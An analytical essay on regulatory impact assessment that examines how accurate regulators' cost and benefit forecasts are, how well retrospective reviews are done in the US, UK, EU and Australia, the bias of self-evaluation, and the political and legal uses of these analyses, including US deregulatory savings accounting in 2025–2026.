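Simpson, an economist at EPA, objected that the usual evidence cannot show whether cost forecasts are biased. A forecasting method is unbiased if its errors average zero, but studies of regulation have mostly reported either the share of forecasts that were too high or the average ratio of forecast to outcome, both of which can mislead.

The share of forecasts that are too high is a misleading measure of bias when costs are skewed. Suppose nine out of ten rules cost €80 million each, the tenth costs €280 million, and nobody can tell in advance which will be the expensive one. The average cost is €100 million, so a regulator that forecasts €100 million for every rule is unbiased, even though nine of its ten forecasts are too high.

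There are good reasons to expect some skew. Analysts often calculate total cost by multiplying the cost per plant by the number of plants. Both numbers are uncertain, and in the rare cases where both are high, the total is very high. In Simpson's simplest example, each number is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and a maximum, and about 60 percent of the totals are below the average. Innovation could add to the skew if companies usually find cheap ways to comply but occasionally fail at great expense.

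Harrington and colleagues found 12 overestimates and two underestimates. If the 14 rules were independent draws with skew as mild as in that example, a split at least that uneven would occur about 4 percent of the time. But real costs may be more skewed, and the rules were not a random sample.

The average ratio of forecast to actual cost can also mislead, because it can make a regulator seem to overestimate costs when its forecasts are too low on average. Suppose a regulator forecasts a cost of €100 million, and the actual cost is equally likely to be €50 million or €200 million. The ratio is then equally likely to be 2 or 0.5, so it averages 1.25, which seems to show that the regulator overestimates costs by 25 percent. But the actual cost averages €125 million, which is €25 million more than the forecast.

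An unbiased forecast of €125 million would look even worse, with ratios of 2.5 and 0.625, which average about 1.56. This is an instance of Jensen's inequality, which implies that when a positive quantity varies, the average of one divided by it is larger than one divided by its average. High outcomes can only push the ratio towards zero, but a few rules that turn out to cost almost nothing can raise the average without limit. Dividing the outcome by the forecast avoids the problem, because the unbiased forecast then gives ratios of 0.4 and 1.6, which average 1.

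Simpson proposed a regression, which fits a straight line through pairs of forecasts and outcomes:

actual cost = α + β × forecast cost + error

If forecasts are unbiased, α should be 0 and β should be 1. Using 18 rules, Simpson estimated α at −0.092 (standard error 0.132) and β at 0.948 (standard error 0.084). Both estimates are within one standard error of their unbiased values, so the test found no evidence of bias.

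But the test could easily have missed a bias. The 95 percent confidence interval for β runs from about 0.77 to 1.13, so the data are compatible with anything from €77 million to €113 million of actual cost for each extra €100 million predicted. The sample had only 18 rules because few studies report usable figures for both forecast and outcome. Of the 28 rules in the later journal version of the study by Harrington and colleagues, for example, Simpson could use seven. Eight of the 18 rules were the unusually well-forecast Dutch ones, and only one came from EPA.

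In the journal version, *Do regulators overestimate the costs of regulation?* (2015), Simpson warns that failing to find bias in limited, noisy data is not strong evidence that there is none. Still, the objection does establish that officials should not lower all cost forecasts on the basis of these counts. Simpson was more troubled by the size of the errors. Even in a sample with no detectable bias, forecasts ranged from about a fifth of the later cost to 11 times that cost.

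### Whether regulators inflate benefits most

Critics of regulation accept that agencies misjudge costs, but argue that exaggerated benefits are a bigger problem. A Cato Institute article stresses that benefits were overstated more often for EPA's rules on toxic air pollution than for any other group of rules in the case studies Morgenstern summarised. The record of these rules is poor. At pulp and paper mills, chloroform fell almost exactly as much as EPA had predicted, but other volatile compounds fell by only about half the forecast amount, and researchers found no significant reduction in soot and dust. In petroleum refining, pharmaceuticals and wood furniture, they found little or no reduction in toxic emissions.

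The critics' best evidence comes from workplace safety rules. OMB could judge the benefit forecasts for 12 of OSHA's rules and found 11 too high. Rules on logging, scaffolds and electric power generation produced no measurable benefit. However, six of the 11 findings come from Seong and Mendeloff, the researchers who questioned OSHA's baseline for electrical work, so much of this evidence depends on one study and its methods.

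The charge that regulators mainly inflate benefits fits OSHA well, but it does not describe regulators in general. The car-safety regulator overestimated benefits for five of eight rules, but it underestimated those of reflective tape on heavy trucks, which prevented two to three times as much harm as forecast. Its worst forecast was for the high-mounted brake light, which delivered an eighth of the predicted benefits at twice the predicted cost. Even so, OMB judged the light very cost-effective. OMB also found that the Energy Department had overestimated the cost of four of its six appliance standards, making them look less worthwhile than they were.

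*Regulatory Benefits*, a study from the Mercatus Center, acknowledges that earlier comparisons disagree about whether agencies overestimate benefits more than costs. It instead checks whether an impact assessment demonstrates a systemic problem and explains how the rule would solve it. An agency that can do neither is less likely to deliver the benefits it promises. But this tests only the agency's reasoning, and a badly argued rule may still work.

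None of these comparisons settles whether agencies overstate the monetary value of benefits. Researchers mostly check physical results, such as tons of pollution or numbers of injuries. They rarely test the value an agency puts on an avoided death, or its assumption about how many deaths a ton of pollution causes. The estimated benefits of clean-air rules depend heavily on such assumptions, so a forecast can be right about the amount of pollution and still be far off about the monetary benefit. A failure to detect any benefit is also ambiguous, because other changes from year to year may hide a small effect.

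### Which rules get studied, and who studies them

Researchers study the rules for which they can find data, and those rules are not typical. Eight of the 25 rules in Harrington and colleagues' sample relied on economic incentives such as tradable permits or road tolls, although such rules are a tiny fraction of all regulation. Public permit prices make costs easy to track, and economists like to study policies they favour. Regulators had overestimated costs for seven of the eight. Incentives leave companies free to find cheap solutions that forecasters did not anticipate, so regulators probably overestimate costs less often in general than they did in this sample.

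Resources for the Future tried to avoid selection bias by studying whole classes of rules, such as all EPA standards for toxic air pollutants. The data proved inadequate, so it invited proposals from researchers instead. Morgenstern quotes the economists Robert Hahn and Paul Tetlock, who warn that academics may pick rules likely to produce a publishable finding. The studies also leave out rules that a government considered but never adopted.

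The samples also overlap. According to Fraas and colleagues, OMB drew on the work of Harrington and colleagues for nine of its 18 EPA rules, and one unpublished study supplied 13. When two counts agree, it is partly because they include the same rules. A small group of people has also done much of the research. Harrington and Morgenstern took part in the British study too. Morgenstern was on leave from EPA when the 1999 paper appeared, and EPA paid for part of it. Simpson, Kopits and Wolverton all worked at EPA. Despite these links, most of the studies report large errors by EPA, so the record is not obviously flattering. Self-assessment did not always hide failure either. In its own evaluations, the car-safety regulator found that it had overestimated the benefits of the brake light and of head restraints in light trucks.

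Even careful researchers can reach opposite conclusions about the same rule. EPA predicted that banning the weedkiller dinoseb would cost peanut farmers about $70 million in the first year. The agency then let them use another chemical, paraquat, which saved them around $400,000 a year. Harrington and colleagues classed the total cost as overestimated. OMB called their description inaccurate and classed the cost as underestimated.

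Later evidence also contradicted an early assessment of the acid rain programme's second phase. Harrington and colleagues judged in 1999 that forecasters had overestimated the phase's cost, but this judgement relied on models because the phase had not yet begun. A case study that Morgenstern summarises examined what power plants did in 2002 and found that the cost was higher than forecasters had predicted. Almost a quarter of the generating units were not using the cheapest way to comply, partly because of political constraints in their states.

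## What regulators' retrospective reviews find and leave out

Most studies of forecast accuracy cover a few dozen rules at most. Governments have told regulators for decades to review their own rules, and routine reviews would show how thousands of forecasts turned out. But many of these reviews never happen, and few of the finished ones estimate what the rule achieved.

### How often regulators look back

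Every US administration since Jimmy Carter's has started a programme to review existing rules. *Learning from Experience* (Aldy, 2014) assessed the one President Obama ordered in 2011. Federal agencies planned more than 650 reviews and finished over a third of them within two years of publishing their final plans. More than 90 percent of the finished reviews led to a change in the regulations.

That last figure may be less remarkable than it looks, because some agencies seem to have relabelled changes they were already making. Aldy looked at 37 actions that eight agencies had listed under the programme. By September 2014, 25 of these had led to final rules, but only 14 of the 25 rules mentioned the programme. Agencies had to report progress every six months, which Aldy thinks encouraged them to pick easy fixes and rules already in preparation.

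Planning for a future review is even rarer. Aldy checked 134 major rules (roughly, those with an economic effect of at least $100 million a year) from OMB's 2013 and 2014 reports, and none came with a plan for one. The George Washington University Regulatory Studies Center, in *Evaluating Retrospective Review of Regulations in 2014* (2015), found no such plan in any of 22 high-priority rules that agencies proposed in 2014. Only 36 percent of the 22 included a number for measuring success. The omission makes later reviews harder. When EPA economists tried to find out what five of the agency's rules had cost, public data were insufficient for four, and the economists had to ask industry experts.

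British law is stricter. Since 2015, a minister who makes regulations affecting business has had to include a review clause, usually with a five-year deadline, or explain its absence. Gibson and Kenche (2024), in *Are regulations achieving their objectives?*, report that departments finish fewer than 40 percent of these reviews on time. Gibson chairs the Regulatory Policy Committee, which checks the reviews and publishes the number overdue. The committee's *Update on progress against Departments' evaluation commitments* (2025) reports a backlog of 85 in April 2025, over 40 percent of it at the transport department. The backlog fell to 47 by December. The committee's *Progress stalls on post-implementation reviews* (2026) reports that it was still 47 in May 2026, because new reviews were becoming overdue while departments made little progress on old ones. Gibson (2026), in *Departments are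 still failing to meet their legal obligations to review regulations*, put it at 40 in November.

The transport department finished seven of its nine overdue reviews between May and November, but four more became overdue, leaving six. The science department, which then handled AI policy, promised to clear its backlog by April 2026 but missed the date. The number of overdue reviews can also fall without anyone finishing one. The Treasury's total dropped partly because officials established that a committee already reviews one of the measures every year.

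Governments require regulators to review different sets of rules, so their completion rates are not directly comparable. Apart from Aldy's American figure, the rates below come from Gibson and Kenche.

| Government | Which rules need a review | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| United States, under Obama | Rules that each agency selected | Over a third of planned reviews within two years |
| United Kingdom | Regulations with a review clause, usually within five years | Under 40 percent on time |
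| Australia | Rules with a substantial or widespread economic effect, and rules that lacked an adequate impact assessment | Close to 100 percent |
| European Union | Laws that the Commission wants to revise | Almost 90 percent in 2022 |

Australia asks for fewer reviews than Britain. Gibson and Kenche also credit pressure from the Australian prime minister on ministers with late reviews, an explanation they got from the head of the office that oversees the system.

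The EU figure includes evaluations that the Commission did alongside the impact assessment for the replacement law. In 2022 the Commission completed only eight stand-alone evaluations, compared with 70 impact assessments. A department that reviews an old law while drafting its successor has a reason to find fault with the old one, so self-review doesn't always favour the existing rule.

### What the reviews measure

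Wiener and Bennear find that in almost every American review, the agency that issued a rule examines only that rule, and mainly asks whether it is still relevant and how to make it cheaper. This is a reasonable way to trim a particular rule, but it misses a good deal.

Suppose three agencies each require hospitals to file a weekly safety report. Each agency reviews its own requirement and finds that it costs little and is useful. None of them discovers that the three reports ask for mostly the same information, because no agency examines the combined burden. Under Obama's programme, agencies were told to consider such cumulative burdens. Aldy searched their progress reports for the word "cumulative" and found one reference to the cumulative effects of regulation, in a reply to public comments.

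A review that covers only costs can recommend cuts, but it can't show whether a rule is worth having or how well the agency forecasts benefits. Wiener and Bennear therefore want governments to choose the reviewer based on the review's purpose. The issuing agency may be the right body to simplify one of its rules, but it is poorly suited to compare forecasting methods across government.

Even the cost figures in American reviews are usually forecasts. The Labor Department estimated that aligning chemical labels with international practice would save $2.5 billion over five years. EPA estimated that removing milk containers from a spill-prevention rule would save about $150 million a year, a figure that the legal scholar Cary Coglianese doubted. Both figures are predictions about changing a rule, not measurements of what the original rule had done. Aldy found that the vast majority of progress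 reports contained no after-the-fact estimate of costs, benefits or effectiveness.

Lutter (2013), in *Regulatory policy*, noticed that the largest saving in EPA's 2011 plan, worth $278 million to $300 million, came from reconsidering a rule on lead paint in homes that had only been proposed. Agencies may also offer little evidence when they judge an existing rule. In 2010, OSHA concluded that its limits on methylene chloride, a toxic solvent, had protected workers without unduly burdening companies. According to Lutter, the review gave no figures for what companies had paid or how far workers' exposure had fallen.

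Lutter also re-examined the studies behind OMB's comparisons of forecasts with outcomes and found only five federal rules for which anyone had measured both the costs and something close to the benefits, such as injuries avoided. For the others, the "benefits" measured were often only indirectly related to people's welfare, such as tons of emissions, or nobody had measured benefits at all. This weakens any claim that regulators forecast benefit-cost ratios about right, even when their errors in benefits and costs seem to cancel out.

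All five rules came from the car-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which has completed 92 evaluations since 1973. Its contractors estimate costs by taking cars apart and pricing the safety equipment piece by piece, so the agency doesn't have to rely on manufacturers' claims. Its analysts estimate effects by comparing cars built before and after a requirement took effect.

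To evaluate the high-mounted brake light, NHTSA compared the ratio of rear impacts to other crashes for cars from model years 1986 to 1989, all of which had the light, with the ratio for 1982 to 1985 cars, most of which did not. Using a ratio removes the effect of anything that changes all types of crash equally, such as miles driven. From this comparison, NHTSA found that the light reduced injuries and damage by less than 5 percent, whereas randomised trials had pointed to 33 percent.

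EPA seldom does anything similar. In September 2012, its review programme listed a single after-the-fact study, which covered only costs. Lutter, whose paper had some funding from the Mercatus Center, thinks the main reason is that EPA has no comparison group like the older cars. Air quality depends on too many things for a simple comparison to isolate the effect of one rule. The law also discourages reviews. For example, EPA may not weaken a drinking-water standard, so it could not act on a finding that one was too strict. But EPA has no practice of carefully reviewing its pesticide rules either, even though the law lets it weigh costs and benefits for those. Lutter adds that managers tend to reward analysis that helps them change policy during their short time in office, which a study of an old rule rarely does.

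Congress once ordered EPA to look back at the entire Clean Air Act. In 1997, the agency estimated that the Act had produced benefits of $6 trillion to $50 trillion over 20 years, at a cost of $523 billion. The central estimate of $22 trillion, roughly equal to the net worth of all American households, depended on an assumption EPA had chosen itself: that without the Act, six American metropolitan areas would have had worse air than Bombay. EPA also did not separate the Act's effects from those of other changes, such as factory closures in the recession of the early 1980s. Even the lowest estimate of benefits is more than ten times the cost, so the benefits could still exceed the cost under a much less extreme assumption.

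British reviews often don't estimate a counterfactual. In *How do you know if a regulation worked?* (2026), the Regulatory Policy Committee complains that too many describe what happened after a regulation without being able to explain why. As an example of what departments could do, it cites a study of the 2019 ban on most letting fees in England. The pandemic, rising interest rates and tax changes also affected the rental market, so simply comparing fees and rents before and after the ban would mislead. The economists Jan David Bakker and Nikhil Datta instead used data on individual lettings and a regression to control for other influences. They estimated that tenants saved £376, landlords lost £74 and letting agents lost £288, with no significant exit of landlords or agents from the market. The data already existed, which undermines the claim that such work is always too expensive.

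### Outside contractors in the EU

Mastenbroek, van Voorst and Meuwese point out in *Closing the regulatory cycle?* that the European Commission may be as reluctant as American agencies to expose its own laws to repeal. But the Commission pays consultants to do most of its evaluations, so researchers can compare their work with that of its own staff.

Researchers scored 153 Commission evaluations from 2000 to 2014 against nine yes-or-no criteria. The average score was 5.6. Most evaluations consulted affected groups and used more than one source of data, but only 57 percent tied their conclusions clearly to the evidence, and only 31 percent gave enough detail for someone else to repeat the work. Scores did not improve over the period.

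Evaluations by outside contractors scored almost two points higher than internal ones, after adjusting for the complexity of the law, the department's evaluation capacity and several political factors. In 77 percent of cases, contractors explained how they measured a law's success, compared with 18 percent for Commission staff. Contractors properly supported their conclusions in 66 percent of cases, compared with 24 percent for staff.

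This is good evidence that contractors write better evaluations, but weak evidence that independence makes evaluations more honest. The researchers scored methods and presentation, and did not check whether contractors reached less favourable verdicts. They attributed the gap mainly to expertise rather than independence, since consultants who want more work from the Commission also have a reason not to be too critical. The Commission chose which evaluations to outsource, and may have kept the simpler or more hurried ones for its own staff.

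Using contractors has not solved the problem either. Regelrådet, Sweden's board for checking impact assessments, reports in *EU conference shows the need to improve quality of evaluations* (2025) that the Regulatory Scrutiny Board found the quality of Commission evaluations reached an all-time low in 2024. Many evaluations relied heavily on the opinions of small groups of people who chose to respond. Such groups can be biased for or against a rule, depending on whether the people it protects or the companies that bear its costs are more likely to respond.

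*The (non-)use of ex post legislative evaluations by the European Commission* followed three high-quality evaluations and found that the Commission sometimes used recommendations that important political actors opposed. Three cases cannot show how often this happens. Gibson and Kenche cite a study for the European Parliament, which found that evaluations quantify effects too rarely for anyone to use them to check the forecasts in the original impact assessments.

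### Self-ratings compared with outside ratings

A weak review is not necessarily biased in the regulator's favor. To test for that bias, researchers would need a set of rules that both the regulator and an outsider had reviewed using the same measure. Few studies come close, so the best evidence comes from other fields.

The World Bank, which lends to governments for development projects, has the most similar arrangement. When a project ends, the team that supervised it writes a completion report and rates the outcome. The Bank's Independent Evaluation Group, whose head reports to the board, not the president, later reviews about a quarter of projects more fully, usually visiting the country, and rates them again.

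*What influences World Bank project evaluations?* (Kilby and Michaelowa, 2016) compares the first and second ratings of about 1,370 projects, grouping each rating as satisfactory or unsatisfactory. The evaluators downgraded 157 projects and upgraded 45, so the share rated satisfactory fell by about eight percentage points from 79 percent.

Kilby and Michaelowa note that there were many more satisfactory projects to downgrade than unsatisfactory ones to upgrade. The evaluators downgraded 14.6 percent of the satisfactory projects and upgraded 15.4 percent of the unsatisfactory ones. These similar rates do not show that project teams and evaluators were equally strict. If they had been, and their ratings differed only through random error, about as many projects should have moved up as down. To match the 157 downgrades, the evaluators would have had to upgrade more than half of the roughly 290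 unsatisfactory projects.

The evaluators also tended to pick projects with good first ratings, which leaves more room for downgrades, but this explains only a small part of the gap. In the wider set of some 5,000 projects that Kilby and Michaelowa studied, 73 percent had a satisfactory first rating. At the same revision rates, 10.7 percent of all projects in that set would be downgraded and 4.2 percent upgraded, a net fall of 6.5 percentage points.

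Two other features of the system could bias the comparison in opposite directions. The evaluators were about twice as likely to select a project if its completion report was poor, and poor reports may contain more inflated ratings, which would exaggerate the gap. But the Independent Evaluation Group has checked every completion report on paper since 1995, so the "first" ratings in the database from then on have already been through one outside correction. The teams' original ratings may therefore have been more generous than the figures suggest.

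Other evidence from the Bank suggests that its self-ratings lean towards optimism. The Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank monitoring weak* (2008) describes an earlier warning from the evaluators, who had found significant differences between the Bank's ratings and their own. The World Bank's *Behind the Mirror* (2016), a study by the same group that drew on interviews with 110 managers and staff, attributes inaccurate ratings of ongoing projects to weak monitoring and optimistic reporting. It concludes that team leaders lacked incentives to report problems early. The evaluators have a stake in these findings too, since their own work serves as a check on the Bank's self-ratings.

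The independent evaluators were not entirely neutral either. Kilby and Michaelowa found that a project was 6 to 10 percentage points more likely to get a satisfactory second rating if its country held a temporary seat on the United Nations Security Council at the time. Evaluators were also more likely to review projects in countries popular with tourists. The second rating is a useful comparison, but it can't be assumed to be correct.

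Research on education also finds that evaluators with a stake in a programme report better results. In *Average Effect Sizes in Developer-Commissioned and Independent Evaluations*, Wolf and colleagues (2020) used studies from the What Works Clearinghouse, an American government database that screens education research for quality. Programmes appeared substantially more effective in studies that their developers had carried out or paid for than in independent ones. The researchers also found evidence that this difference did not arise simply because developers had tested better programmes.

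There is more evidence from medicine. Lundh and colleagues (2017) combined 75 papers in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a Cochrane review of medical research. Drug and device studies with industry funding reported favourable results for effectiveness 27 percent more often than other studies, and reached favourable conclusions 34 percent more often. For example, if 60 out of 100 independent studies found a treatment effective, about 76 out of 100 industry-funded studies would. Standard checks of research methods did not explain the difference. A company can run a sound trial and still help its product by comparing it with a weak competitor or by leaving disappointing results unpublished.

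### What carries over to regulators

Given these findings, it is reasonable to expect a regulator with something to lose to report better results than an outsider would. The tendency appears across fields with different methods and kinds of evaluator, including a public institution that doesn't profit from a good rating. The medical evidence also implies that a review can meet every technical standard and still mislead, because the reviewer may have chosen a question with a convenient answer.

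But the size of the effect doesn't transfer to regulation. Drug trials have control groups, and studies of school programmes often do. Most regulations apply to everyone at once, so the reviewer usually has to estimate what would have happened without the rule. That leaves more room for judgment, and possibly for bias. EPA's choice of counterfactual for the Clean Air Act had no close equivalent in the medical studies. NHTSA has much less freedom to choose a flattering answer because it can compare newer cars with older ones.

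A regulator can also protect its reputation by not reviewing its rules. The World Bank requires a completion report for every project, so its teams can't easily avoid giving a rating, though they can inflate it. The law requires British departments to review many of their rules, but they still miss the deadlines. If they delay the reviews they expect to be embarrassing, the published ones will make regulation look better than it is, even if each is honest. Nobody has shown that this happens, and some of the overdue reviews were waiting for related work elsewhere in the department.

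A regulator's interest can also change direction. A drug company always wants its product to succeed, but a new government may want its predecessor's rules to fail. Gibson and Kenche point out that an incoming American president appoints the leaders of both the agency that reviews a rule and the White House office that examines the review. Aldy sees a similar problem in past programmes, many of which began from the assumption that regulation was too burdensome.

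### The case for reviewing in-house

The regulator still influences a review that outsiders take over. Gibson and Kenche note that outsiders would generally depend on the department for data and for an account of what happened. An agency can also build up methods over decades, as NHTSA has done using dismantled cars and crash records.

People inside an agency may also be more likely to act on what they find. Devex reported in *World Bank failing to follow watchdog advice, says IEG report* that, according to the Independent Evaluation Group, the Bank's managers had failed to act on most of the group's advice. Managers draw up plans in response to the group's recommendations, but they are not obliged to adopt them.

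In-house reviews often go unused too. The Regulatory Policy Committee, in *From review to reform* (2026), says it has seen many British reviews in which a department found good evidence for changing a regulation and then did nothing. It wants every such review to name a responsible official and set a timetable. The World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group found that most staff did not consider the bank's self-evaluation system a source of timely and credible information. In Obama's programme, agencies had begun some of the changes before the reviews, so the high rate of change is not strong evidence that they used the reviews. Even at NHTSA, analysts told Lutter that it was hard to trace a policy decision to any one evaluation, because the agency also relies on crash tests and engineering studies.

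As a compromise, Aldy suggests that agencies consider giving reviews to officials who neither wrote the rule nor enforce it. Those officials would have access to the agency's records and expertise without judging their own work. They would still answer to the same leadership, so the arrangement would reduce personal embarrassment more than political pressure.

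## How impact assessments are used in political decisions

How much political pressure distorts an assessment depends partly on why officials produce it. If they have not yet chosen a policy, they can use the analysis to compare options, and an honest estimate serves them best. If a minister has already decided, they need a document that defends the decision, and an estimate that undercuts it becomes a problem. Presidents and finance ministries also use assessments to control the agencies and departments below them. An agency knows far more than the president about the companies it regulates, so requiring it to publish a rule's likely effects gives the White House, and anyone the rule would hurt, a chance to object in time. Some officials write an assessment only because a procedure requires one.

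The same document can serve several of these purposes. For example, a minister might promise in an election campaign to make companies test their hiring software, and leave officials to work out from the analysis whether testing every three years would be enough.

### How common each use is

In *The Many Uses of Regulatory Impact Assessment*, Dunlop, Maggetti and colleagues (2012) re-analysed 31 case studies of British and EU assessments. They concluded that it was "not so rare" for officials to learn something useful for making policy from an assessment.

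A conference draft of the study, *What's an Impact Assessment to Do?* (2010), gives counts for 32 cases from two projects the European Commission funded and a contractor's evaluation of the Commission's own system. The researchers scored each case on 42 variables, such as whether the work started early and whether politicians got involved, then looked for combinations of conditions that went with each use.

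| Use | What it meant | UK cases | EU cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formality | The assessment had little connection with the real decision | 5 | 12 |
| Political | Politicians intervened in the analysis or used it for control or advantage | 4 | 9 |
| Learning | The analysis informed the policy or the department's planning | 6 | 7 |
| Dialogue | The process opened a discussion with affected groups | 0 | 5 |

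In some of the political cases, assessments were clearly used to justify policies. British officials assessed a National Lottery bill to get it ministerial clearance. The Commission's groundwater assessment had to show convincingly that the policy already chosen was right. By contrast, the case study of the EU's sugar reform describes the assessment as "a real policy shaping process".

The counts add up to more than 32 because some assessments had more than one use. Four of the 13 political cases were also among the 13 cases of learning. In one of them, on medical prescriptions, the minister had dictated the favoured option, but the researchers still found that officials learned from the analysis. Political involvement therefore does not rule out learning, but may make it less likely, since the researchers found no learning in 11 of the 17 cases in which politicians took part.

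The sample probably makes the Commission look better than it should, because most of the cases date from 2004 to 2006, when its system was new and several directors wanted to show off their first assessments. One official's director wanted "a perfect example".

### Scoring the documents

Case studies are slow, so researchers who want to cover more assessments usually grade the documents. Robert Hahn and Patrick Dudley (2007) checked 74 American analyses of environmental rules against 76 yes-or-no criteria. *Has Economic Analysis Improved Regulatory Decisions?* (Hahn and Tetlock 2008) reports that the average analysis met 30.0 of the criteria up to 1990 and 30.5 afterwards, and that 69 percent of the analyses gave no figure for net benefits. Two analyses counted the lives a rule would save but put no monetary value on any benefit, though this would have taken a single multiplication.

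European assessments did worse than American ones in an early comparison. Only 19 percent of 70 European Commission assessments gave a best estimate of total costs, compared with 65 percent of the American ones, although different people scored the two sets using different standards. Later findings are more positive. Fritsch, Radaelli and colleagues studied 477 British and 251 Commission assessments and found that quality had improved steadily. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) gave 143 recent Commission assessments an average score of 3.5, which it calls "satisfactory".

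The Mercatus Center's Regulatory Report Card requires more judgment than a checklist. *Regulatory Impact Analysis and Litigation Risk* (Carrigan, Ellig and Xie, 2024) describes how two trained graders read each proposed rule and its analysis, and give zero to five points for each of four parts: the problem, the alternatives, the benefits and the costs. For 126 American rules proposed between 2008 and 2013, the average score was 10.7 out of 20, with a range of 2 to 18. The graders found that agencies had explained how the analysis affected their decisions for 53 of the 126 rules.

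The creators of these American scorecards favour cost-benefit analysis. Hahn directed a joint centre of two Washington think tanks, the American Enterprise Institute and Brookings, and he and Tetlock argue for more such analysis. Jerry Ellig, who helped to develop the Report Card at the Mercatus Center, wants courts to enforce the quality of the analysis. But the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found similar gaps. It reviewed rules with large economic effects from 2011 to 2013, and *Judicial Review of Regulatory Impact Analysis* (Bull and Ellig, 2017) reports that 20 percent did not discuss alternatives and 67 percent did not calculate net benefits.

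Scorecards are good evidence of what agencies leave out of their assessments, but they provide very little evidence of accuracy. The most and least favourable versions of the hiring-software estimate would get the same marks on a yes-or-no checklist, because both state costs, benefits and a net benefit. Report Card graders might notice a poorly supported assumption, but they can't compare the analysis with the outcome, which isn't yet known when they grade it. Scorecards also miss cases where no assessment was written, such as the Commission's 2025 amendments to the AI Act.

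Harrington and Morgenstern add that Hahn's scorecards count every analysis equally. EPA spends more on analysing its most expensive rules, so the analyses of the rules that account for most of the cost may be better than average.

A scorecard can also hint at how officials used an analysis. An analysis with no alternatives probably had little influence on the design of the rule. In Hahn's earlier sample of 48 analyses, only a quarter gave costs and benefits for alternatives. An analysis that includes alternatives may still have had little influence, because officials can add weak ones just to make their favoured option look good.

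### Whether weak analysis loses in court

Opponents can use a published assessment against the government that wrote it. In 2005, the British government adopted a rule requiring companies to report more to investors, then announced that it would revoke the rule to show that it was cutting red tape. The environmental group Friends of the Earth challenged the decision in court. According to Dunlop and colleagues, the government's assessment of the rule helped the challenge because it had shown that the rule affected many groups, while the government had consulted only selected businesses before dropping it. The government agreed to consult again, and Parliament later passed a weaker version of the requirement.

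American agencies face lawsuits more often, and some observers think they now write their analyses mainly for judges. To see whether better analysis helps rules survive in court, Carrigan and colleagues tracked legal challenges to the 126 rules from the Report Card. Courts struck down at least part of 23. Overall, the quality of an analysis was not linked to the rule's survival. But where the agency had explained how it used the analysis, each extra point on the quality score (out of 20) was associated with a 3.7 percentage point lower probability of defeat.

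Explaining how the analysis influenced the rule seemed to raise the risk of defeat only when the analysis was very poor, with a score of five or less. An agency with an analysis that bad therefore has an incentive to treat it as a formality and keep quiet about it.

The finding is plausible but fragile. The statistical model has 25 explanatory variables and only 23 defeats to explain, although the researchers got similar results without the control variables. They also counted any successful challenge to the sections of law a rule had changed as a defeat, whether or not the judges had criticised the analysis.

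Bull and Ellig read 42 cases in which appeal courts had examined an agency's economic analysis, and saw no clear bias for or against regulation in the rulings. According to a summary by Carrigan and colleagues, judges rejected the challenge to the analysis in 57 percent of cases. When they ruled against the agency, 44 percent of the decisions implied that it had regulated too much and 56 percent too little. So an agency risks losing in court if it argues badly for a rule or for repealing one.

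### Putting a price on cleaner air

EPA's estimates of the health benefits of cleaner air show how an agency can stretch an assessment in either direction. The Mercatus Center argues that EPA inflated these benefits for new rules by assuming that no level of fine particles is safe. EPA's current leadership makes a related complaint, quoted in the newspaper The Republic, that the agency's past use of single figures without ranges led the public to believe it understood the effects better than it did.

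In January 2026, EPA stopped putting a monetary value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone. It made the change in its analysis of a rule on pollution from the gas turbines used in power plants. The New York Times' *E.P.A. to Stop Considering Lives Saved by Limiting Air Pollution* (2026) describes the rule as weakening the existing limits and reports that the change applies to everything EPA's air office proposes, including the repeal of limits on greenhouse gases from power plants. Arnold & Porter's *Cost Benefit Analysis in Clean Air Act Rulemaking* (2026), a law firm's briefing, notes that the agency will still count tons of emissions while it considers other methods.

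EPA's concern about uncertainty is reasonable, but the usual remedy for false precision is to publish a range. EPA still estimates the costs to industry in dollars, although past cost forecasts have often been badly wrong too. Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* objects that the turbine analysis considers only those costs. Leaving health benefits out of the net benefit makes any weakening of an air-quality rule look better and any new rule look worse.

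Judges may not accept this. Jeff Holmstead, who ran EPA's air office under President George W. Bush, told the broadcaster NPR that the agency must consider both costs and benefits but that courts have not said how (remarks posted by his law firm, Bracewell, 2026). However, a federal appeals court found a fuel-economy rule arbitrary partly because the car-safety regulator had not put a monetary value on carbon emissions, even though the law behind that rule did not require a cost-benefit analysis.

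### Counting savings from repeal

The US government's official accounts of deregulation also leave out benefits. Executive Order 14192, which President Trump issued in early 2025, requires agencies to take ten deregulatory actions for every new regulatory one and to keep the total cost of new rules well below zero. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), OMB's rule-review office, tracks the totals. Its *Regulatory Reform under Executive Order 14192* lists 646 deregulatory actions and five regulatory ones for fiscal year 2025, a ratio of 129 to 1, and claims savings of $211.8 billion.

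The ratio depends on counting regulatory and deregulatory actions differently. Under OIRA's *Accounting Methods under Executive Order 14192*, a regulatory action counts only if it is "significant", but a deregulatory action can be anything that cuts costs, including the withdrawal of a guidance document. OIRA says it wants to encourage agencies to remove small burdens as well as large ones. If only changes to the Code of Federal Regulations count as deregulation, the ratio falls to 43 to 1. In *The Regulatory Costberg is melting*, the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank that supports deregulation, gets a ratio of about 2 to 1 for economically significant rules in 2026.

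The $211.8 billion in savings is equivalent to about $14.8 billion a year. OIRA normally assumes that each saving lasts forever and discounts future years at 7 percent, so it divides the yearly saving by 0.07 to get the total. The White House (2025) advertised that total as more than $600 for every American, which comes to about $42 per person a year.

These savings count only the costs avoided and don't subtract the benefits lost. Suppose the government repealed the rule on hiring software, which cost €40 million a year and, on the regulator's first estimates, produced €50 million a year in benefits. The country would be €10 million a year worse off, but under OIRA's method the repeal would appear as a saving of €571 million.

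Some of the costs counted as saved may never have existed. *Behind the $211.8 Billion* (2026), from George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center, points out that 61 percent of the savings came from the Treasury, which had not changed a single regulation. It had mostly declared old tax guidance obsolete, including guidance on provisions that Congress had repealed years earlier. The Department of Homeland Security claimed $47.7 billion in savings, and its actions included cancelling chemical-security standards that had already lapsed in 2023. It is hard to see what companies were still spending to comply with them. OIRA has not published the worksheets for individual actions, so outsiders can't check the estimates.

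The researchers think the slowdown in new regulation is real. Agencies issued 43 economically significant final rules in 2025, down from 129 in 2024, though outgoing administrations usually issue many rules in their last year. The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, also finds large savings in its review of the year, *2025* (2026), but puts them at $129.7 billion, mostly from two actions. It says elsewhere that the estimates probably differ because they cover different dates and agencies.

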